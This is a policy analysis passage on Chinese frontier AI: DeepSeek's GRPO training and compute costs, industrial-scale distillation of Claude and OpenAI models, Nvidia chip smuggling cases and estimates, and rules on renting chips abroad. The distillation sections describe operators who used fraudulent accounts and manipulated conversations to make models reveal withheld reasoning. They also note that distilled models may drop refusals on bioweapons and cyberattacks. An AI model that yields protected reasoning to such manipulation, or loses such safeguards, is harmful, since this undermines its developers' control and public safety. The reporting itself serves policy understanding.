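R1 started from V3's pretrained model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit their co-author Junxiao Song with proposing its training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO does without the second model that many systems, including T1's, run beside the first to estimate how well an attempt is going. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

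advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

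The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO. The company first trained R1-Zero without any worked examples. Rewards came from simple rule-based checks, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code the model wrote. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with a small set of worked examples and then applied GRPO. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on those. A last round of GRPO added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

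All of this took much less compute than pretraining. In the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek put R1's training at 147,000 chip-hours, mainly on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That is less than 6 per cent of V3's pretraining hours. Longer agent tasks use more inference for each attempt, and DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the later stages of V3.2's training had cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining.

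### Why V3 did not test the current controls

Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s in late 2024. V3 is therefore not evidence of what a developer does after losing access to such chips.

The first version of the controls spared chips with slow links, such as the H800, but DeepSeek's engineers got round most of that handicap with software. BIS had already dropped the condition on link speed more than a year before V3 appeared, so V3 mainly confirms that the original rule spared chips it should have covered. Going by Epoch AI's figure for how long leading chips stay in use at the frontier, H800s may remain useful until about 2027.

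DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because they were half as efficient in their training methods and half as efficient in their use of data. V3 must have removed much of that inefficiency within months. But DeepSeek remained short of compute, and its December 2025 paper on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having had less training compute than the leading American models.

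*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger successor. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times the figure for V3 and about a hundredth of the estimates for the largest American runs of 2026. The report's introduction does not give the type of chip, the number or the hours, all of which the introduction to the V3 report gave.

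Reuters reported in February 2026 that, according to a senior American official, DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States had not allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If that is true, V4 is evidence of smuggling or of access abroad, and little evidence that strong models can be trained on older chips. The size of the training run doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, because at V3's speed the same 2,048 H800s could have finished V4-Pro's pretraining, though slowly, in a little over five months. DeepSeek also runs some of its models on Huawei's chips, but running a model is easier than training one.

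### Whom efficiency helps

The usual reading of DeepSeek's success is that better methods make chips matter less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had explained more than a year earlier why this is only half right. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on its training compute. Over time, cheaper hardware and better algorithms raise the performance that any given sum will buy. This has two consequences:

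- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys higher performance, and this applies to the largest budgets too.

Suppose a new method makes all compute three times as effective. A developer with enough chips for 10²⁵ FLOP can now train a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁵, and a developer with enough for 10²⁷ can train one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷, which nobody has done yet. The larger developer still has a hundred times as much effective compute. It will also be the first to reach any new ability, including dangerous ones, and the smaller developer will reach the same ability later.

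Pilz and his co-authors mention several things that can change this pattern. Leaders may keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap, or publish their models' parameters, which closes it immediately. Some tasks also have a performance ceiling. Once the leader scores 99 per cent on a test, it has almost no room to improve, and everyone else catches up. Scores near the ceiling can therefore make a laggard look level with the leader when it is still behind.

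DeepSeek's own models show the access effect clearly. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's. Before fine-tuning, it beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, and with enough thinking time it reasons about as well as GPT-5.2, a leading American model of late 2025. The larger model, V4-Pro, is also more efficient on long tasks. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and a tenth of the memory for keys and values, so a developer short of chips can run many more agents at once.

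The effect on performance has been just as real. DeepSeek's largest training run roughly tripled in size between V3 and V4. At the American growth rate of fivefold a year, it would have grown nine to eleven times over the same period. DeepSeek says its reasoning results trail the American frontier by three to six months. New abilities have also tended to appear in the United States first. In June 2026 Anthropic was warning that Chinese companies might soon match the hacking skills of its Mythos Preview model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in those skills.

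The record since 2025 therefore supports both effects. The performance effect has determined who reaches an ability first, and the access effect has meant that others follow. This is mixed news for the safety argument. Chip controls can lengthen the delay before others follow, and Pilz and colleagues recommend using that time to build defences, but better methods will eventually bring each ability within reach of a state with far fewer chips.

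### How much was copied

The access effect assumes that a laggard discovers better methods or reads about them, but the laggard can also learn directly from the leader's model. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, wrote that most people saw DeepSeek's early release as a "Sputnik moment", and argued that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

Companies routinely use distillation on their own models. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of an R1-series model. To pass on an agent's skills, a developer gives the stronger model (the teacher) a task such as repairing a program. The developer records the teacher's reasoning, commands and results, discards the failed attempts, and trains a weaker model (the student) to imitate the rest. These recordings are the worked examples for the warm-up stage of agent training. The teacher can also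 invent practice tasks and grade the student's attempts.

American companies forbid competitors from doing this with their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month. Alibaba was later accused in a letter to lawmakers, which Uren describes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers at once, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

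| Company accused | Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 (reported February 2026) | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million (February) | tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million (February) | coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June (reported June) | not broken down |
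| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July (reported September) | records of Claude's reasoning |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. DeepSeek's operators asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Hacker News also quotes Anthropic as finding that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had passed their own users' conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude to obtain its replies.

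OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract its models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators manipulated conversations so that the models reproduced this reasoning, without breaking the encryption around it. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people at Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

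The US government has made the strongest accusations. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six firms, called distillation the "critical core" of their development, and said the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. It also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

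Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek conflicts with the release dates of the models they cite. They list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of these, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1, the versions that caused the sensation, and could have contributed only to later ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, when the period the agencies give had ended. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, so DeepSeek could have distilled OpenAI's models for the original versions.

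DeepSeek had answered that charge in 2025, while its R1 paper was under review at Nature. It said it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's output, but the web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. China responded to the later accusations by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Other critics found the complaint hypocritical. In its coverage of the February accusations, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied.

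Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation improved the Chinese models, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* makes the same point about the September disclosures. The counts of exchanges allow a rough judgement. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a negligible amount of text beside V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, but not beside the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune R1. The Alibaba campaign was a thousand times larger than DeepSeek's. Copying probably contributed a good deal to the agent skills of several Chinese models in 2026. It cannot explain V3's low training compute, because conversations with Claude or GPT-4o would not have taught DeepSeek's engineers how to hide the delays in the links between H800 chips.

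### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so distillers go through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic now looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and shares what it finds with other companies. It has tightened identity checks for the account types fraudsters used most, and is working on ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers.

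Uren doubts that any of this will do much. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and a trade supplies them at prices 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. It provides foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and its agents have travelled to poor countries to recruit real people for identity checks. The resellers record their customers' conversations and sell the records to model developers. A company that buys them never has to contact Anthropic, which sees only what looks like normal use.

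Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In June 2026, the US government considered adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but held back to avoid a quarrel with the Chinese government.

The US briefly tried something more drastic in 2026, when a directive put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to limit foreign access. Uren thinks this probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Uren bet that Chinese resellers were already at work on Fable, and in September the agencies reported that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data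 to train its Kimi K3. A chip seller delivers a physical object once to a known address, whereas a company that sells a model has to find the distillers among the millions of customers who receive its output every day.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation works best on skills that a model can show in writing. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output, and it solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that they trained with large-scale reinforcement learning alone solved 47 per cent. One reason may be that, under GRPO, a weak model learns nothing from a hard task if all its attempts fail. Imitating a stronger model can bring it to the point where it sometimes succeeds. This especially helps agents, because a weak model almost never completes a task of several hundred steps by luck.

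Distillation transfers habits of reasoning more easily than facts. V4-Flash nearly equals V4-Pro at reasoning when it is allowed to reason for longer, but it has less factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. A distiller can also hardly write prompts that cover all of the teacher model's knowledge. When DeepSeek merges its own specialist models into one, it has the student model write an answer and then compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's, which conveys far more than the text alone. Claude's customers receive only text, without these probabilities, and do not normally see all of its reasoning, which is why distillers go to such lengths to extract that reasoning.

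Copying also doesn't provide the chips to run the student, or a student model strong enough to learn from its teacher. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for controlling them. But training the student on the teacher's outputs takes very few chips. If R1's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them with a model of V3's size would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 700 chip-hours on H800s. Even 151 million exchanges of that length would take only about a twentieth of V3's pretraining compute. Export controls can limit the pretraining before this step and the reinforcement learning after it, where chips matter more, but they barely limit the copying itself.

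A developer that relied on distillation alone would also stay behind the American models, though perhaps by only a few months, because it would have to wait for each new model before copying it. Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, both of which depend on compute. Anthropic warns that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, since a distiller collects examples of skill and has no need to collect refusals.

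## Megaspeed and Super Micro: how many banned chips reached China

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were once legal to sell in China. H100s and the newer Blackwell chips have no legal supplier there, so smugglers provide them. Nobody has counted how many have arrived. Public records identify a few hundred individual chips, and the largest estimate is about a million. Most of the evidence for totals between those figures comes from two disputed cases.

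### The chips Nvidia could not find

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, was once part of a Chinese games business called 7Road. It installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that some of the servers were then sent to China, which would have been illegal.

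According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, the newest of the chips. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's findings.

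Missing chips may not have been smuggled, since new servers can sit in storage until a data centre has power for them. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

The 50,000 chips could have been in warehouses, but leaving them there would have been expensive. At the average price Megaspeed paid, they cost about $1.7 billion, and a rental company earns nothing from hardware in storage. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published its findings in December 2025. Until Nvidia publishes the warehouse count, outsiders cannot tell whether the chips were smuggled, stored, or some of each.

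### Two years to a blacklisting

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

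The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. He said he had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Commerce then halted its inquiry, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges against Megaspeed were public by 1 December 2026.

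The delay may have let Megaspeed get more chips. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server maker, so Nvidia's refusal to sell may not have cut off its supply, whereas an Entity List designation would have applied to every seller.

BIS made that designation on 23 November 2026, for Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Sellers now need a licence to supply these firms with anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, not on a finding that diversion had occurred. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the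 listing covers chips made abroad, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses for that purpose. BIS officials replied that existing rules cover those chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

More investigators might not have sped up the listing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a designation that stalled for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. President Trump defended his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China.

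### Super Micro, Aperia and a guilty plea

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that he and other employees directed about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a pass-through company, and that brokers then moved them on. Bloomberg reported that OBON, a Bangkok firm, received the servers.

The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Bangkok firm received. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, for April and May 2025, but prosecutors also write in it that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore treats anything from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion as plausible.

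Electricity use provides some independent evidence, and it suggests that OBON didn't run all the servers in Thailand. Grunewald calculates that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. This doesn't show where the servers went. The same test is less useful for Megaspeed, because Malaysia has more capacity. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put it at about 1.3 gigawatts, and all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips would have needed only a fraction of that.

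In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. A much smaller American case has already led to a plea deal. In that case, a Texas businessman used Hao Global, a Houston shell company, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo over eight months from October 2024, according to The Wire China. Based on the plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

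| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | charged March 2026; still an allegation in Grunewald's account of November 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | no public charges by 1 December 2026; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | plea deal |

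Epoch AI compiled the quantities in this table, along with those for eight other cases. The total for all twelve is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of it. If Nvidia did locate all of Megaspeed's chips, the amount allegedly smuggled would fall by two fifths.

Other evidence comes from inside China, where selling the banned chips is not a crime, so sellers have less reason to hide. Tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a Chinese server company, obtained about 300 servers containing banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. At eight chips to a server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor,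 according to Chinese financing documents that Moonshot disputes.

### How analysts estimate the total

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, counts only chips that documents mention explicitly. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Kondi also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, which would buy roughly 400 H100s at the launch price. Her method misses most of the trade because smugglers have good reason not to name the chips on forms, and she expects her findings to understate it.

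To include the part of the trade that nobody has seen, Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with the alleged cases, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists probably detect. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25 per cent, and its range runs from 10 to 80 per cent. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total is then:

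- about 190,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light
- 600,000 if 25 per cent does
- 1.5 million if 10 per cent does

Epoch AI's own result for this half has a median of 530,000 and nearly the same spread. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are caught, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are caught about as often.

The second estimate starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000. A few very large sellers, real or imagined, could dominate the result. Journalists also published fewer counts of sellers in 2025, when the trade was probably largest.

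Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI compares this with two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the Center for a New American Security, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of their model of the black market.

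Grunewald's November article adds a much larger allegation, reported by The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report cites two people who know the executive, which is thin support for so large a number. Some of the 240,000 may be chips that Megaspeed bought, so adding that figure to Megaspeed's purchases could count the same chips twice.

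### Trade records and the 1.5 gigawatts

Another approach is to compare Taiwan's and China's trade statistics. When a server made in Taiwan goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import of Taiwanese origin. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China's figure for server imports from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for server exports to China.

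Such a gap is only an indirect measure of smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may ship to China through a third country. Nanos and his co-authors acknowledge this but point out that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and that the average rose sharply in 2026. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, $11 billion is about 220,000 chips.

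Some of these expensive servers may have been legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have entered mainland China under US licences, and at the H100's launch price they would account for about $1.4 billion. An average price can also hide a mix of cheap machines and a few very expensive ones. But the statistics miss any server whose paperwork describes it as something else.

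Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They rely partly on private sources, so outsiders can't check the whole calculation. To compare their figure with the others, assume that each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.07 million H100-equivalents

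The true figure is higher if Blackwells make up much of the total, because they do more computation per watt. It would also be about twice as high if SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips themselves, around 700 watts for an H100.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of a million is compatible with Epoch AI's 660,000 because SemiAnalysis was writing eleven months later. Epoch AI estimated that about 480,000 H100-equivalents arrived in 2025. If smuggling continued at that rate, the total would have reached 1.1 million by the end of November 2026, although Epoch AI warned that the break-up of several large operations might have reduced the flow.

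| Estimate | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kondi | 2023 to January 2026 | 56 named chips and 50 shipments, $15.1 million in all |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (range 20,000 to 800,000) |
| Zakaria | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | to late 2026 | over 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents |

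On these estimates, the true number is probably several hundred thousand or more, well above the tens of thousands Amodei was prepared to accept in January 2025.

The effect of smuggling on agent training depends on how many of the chips end up in one place. In 2024, the New York Times found a seller who described a single order of 2,000 chips, about as many as were in the cluster that trained V3. Smuggling on that scale puts V3-sized runs within reach of many Chinese buyers. All the Super Micro chips together could complete a run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about seven months, if a single developer had them and could link them into one cluster. There is no public evidence that any developer did so.

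Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a developer with a fixed budget gets only half to two thirds of the chips it could have bought legally. The controls therefore still limit buyers who evade them, though much less than an effective ban would.

### What Jensen Huang now admits

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. In November 2026, when reporters were asking about Megaspeed, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips. On 1 December House members questioned him for 11 hours behind closed doors. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show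 what the company had been told.

Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee and told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

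Huang's prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more guarded. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. A company that asked its customers few questions could truthfully write the same. Huang also promised that Nvidia would keep investigating Megaspeed, which is hard to reconcile with having already counted every chip. His testimony ends the dispute over whether smuggling happens, but he gave no quantity, so it doesn't narrow the estimates of how many chips reached China.

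### Finding the chips after the sale

BIS has little money to enforce the export controls. Its budget is a fraction of the sums moving through the trade (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The Commerce and Justice departments defend their record by pointing to seventeen defendants charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Prosecutions can help analysts by revealing years of earlier shipments, but only after the chips have reached China.

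Some of the warning signs were visible before the sale. In most of the cases Grunewald reviews, a little-known company bought far more chips than it had a clear business use for. A seller could compare each large order with the data-centre space and electricity the buyer has under contract. In the OBON case, that check would have raised the question of where in Thailand the servers were to run. Nvidia has more of this information than BIS does, but it loses the sale if it asks and the buyer's answer is unsatisfactory.

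Location checks would continue after delivery. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time until the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means a round trip of less than 2,000 kilometres and a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

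With such a system, Nvidia could have located Megaspeed's running chips in a day, without sending staff to eight data centres. Chips in a warehouse have no power and would not have responded, so Nvidia would still have had to inspect them, and to treat a long period without a response as a reason to stop selling. The system would also do little about the chips already in China, unless Nvidia could add the function through software that their owners had to install.

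Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Dishonest customers will refuse to use such a system if they can. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI supports, would require location checks on controlled chips and make sellers report suspected diversion. In late November 2026 it was on course to become part of the year-end defence legislation, and Congress might pass it within weeks.

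The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile moved some of its scrutiny to before the sale. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the Southeast Asian countries on that list, so the rule is already having an effect there. But the people who ran Hao Global bought their chips in Texas, and Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips.

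## Kimi K3 and rented chips abroad: the November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre instead of buying the same chips smuggled into China, where they can cost twice the manufacturer's price. The developer could send its code and data over a network and download the trained model. This didn't count as exporting the chips to China because they stayed in Malaysia.

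### Why renting was not an export

US export law governs goods, software and technical knowledge. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes the position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that no software export occurred when a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it, and received only the results, without any code, licence key or controlled technology.

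A training run produces a model. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is a file of about 1.3 terabytes, which an ordinary fast connection can download in three hours.

The headquarters test that BIS introduced in October 2023 made buying chips abroad much harder than renting them. Under the test, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy a single server of H100s, but it could rent ten thousand H100s from another company there without one. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the test still applied, although the agency had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

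### What is known about Moonshot's chips

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, builds its Kimi models to work as agents. It said Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Anthropic and US agencies have accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Kimi K3, a later model, may owe some of its skills to that distillation. The accusations are not evidence of how well K3 handles a long task.

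Moonshot's 2025 technical report on the original Kimi K2 named H800s as the training chips. It listed 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, slightly less than V3. The hardware used to train K3 is less certain. Chinese financing documents, which Bloomberg reported on in November 2026, describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to Grunewald's description of the documents, a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer sold the servers to a drone distributor, which now rents them to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are accurate, they don't establish that K3 was trained on these servers, because a rental contract doesn't show which model the tenant trained.

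If the documents are right, someone first had to get the servers into China, which was already illegal without a licence. The November rule applies to data centres wherever they are, so it formally covers large rentals inside China too. But it mainly threatens operators with the loss of future chip exports, and an owner who bought banned chips on the Chinese black market was not relying on legal exports. The rule can do much more about the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

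### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The policy institute IFP made the most detailed forecast, counting Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. IFP expected rented compute to grow faster than the rest. The South China Morning Post covered the forecast in October 2026, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarizes that coverage in Russian, including the main figures.

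| H100-equivalents available to China | 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All other sources | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

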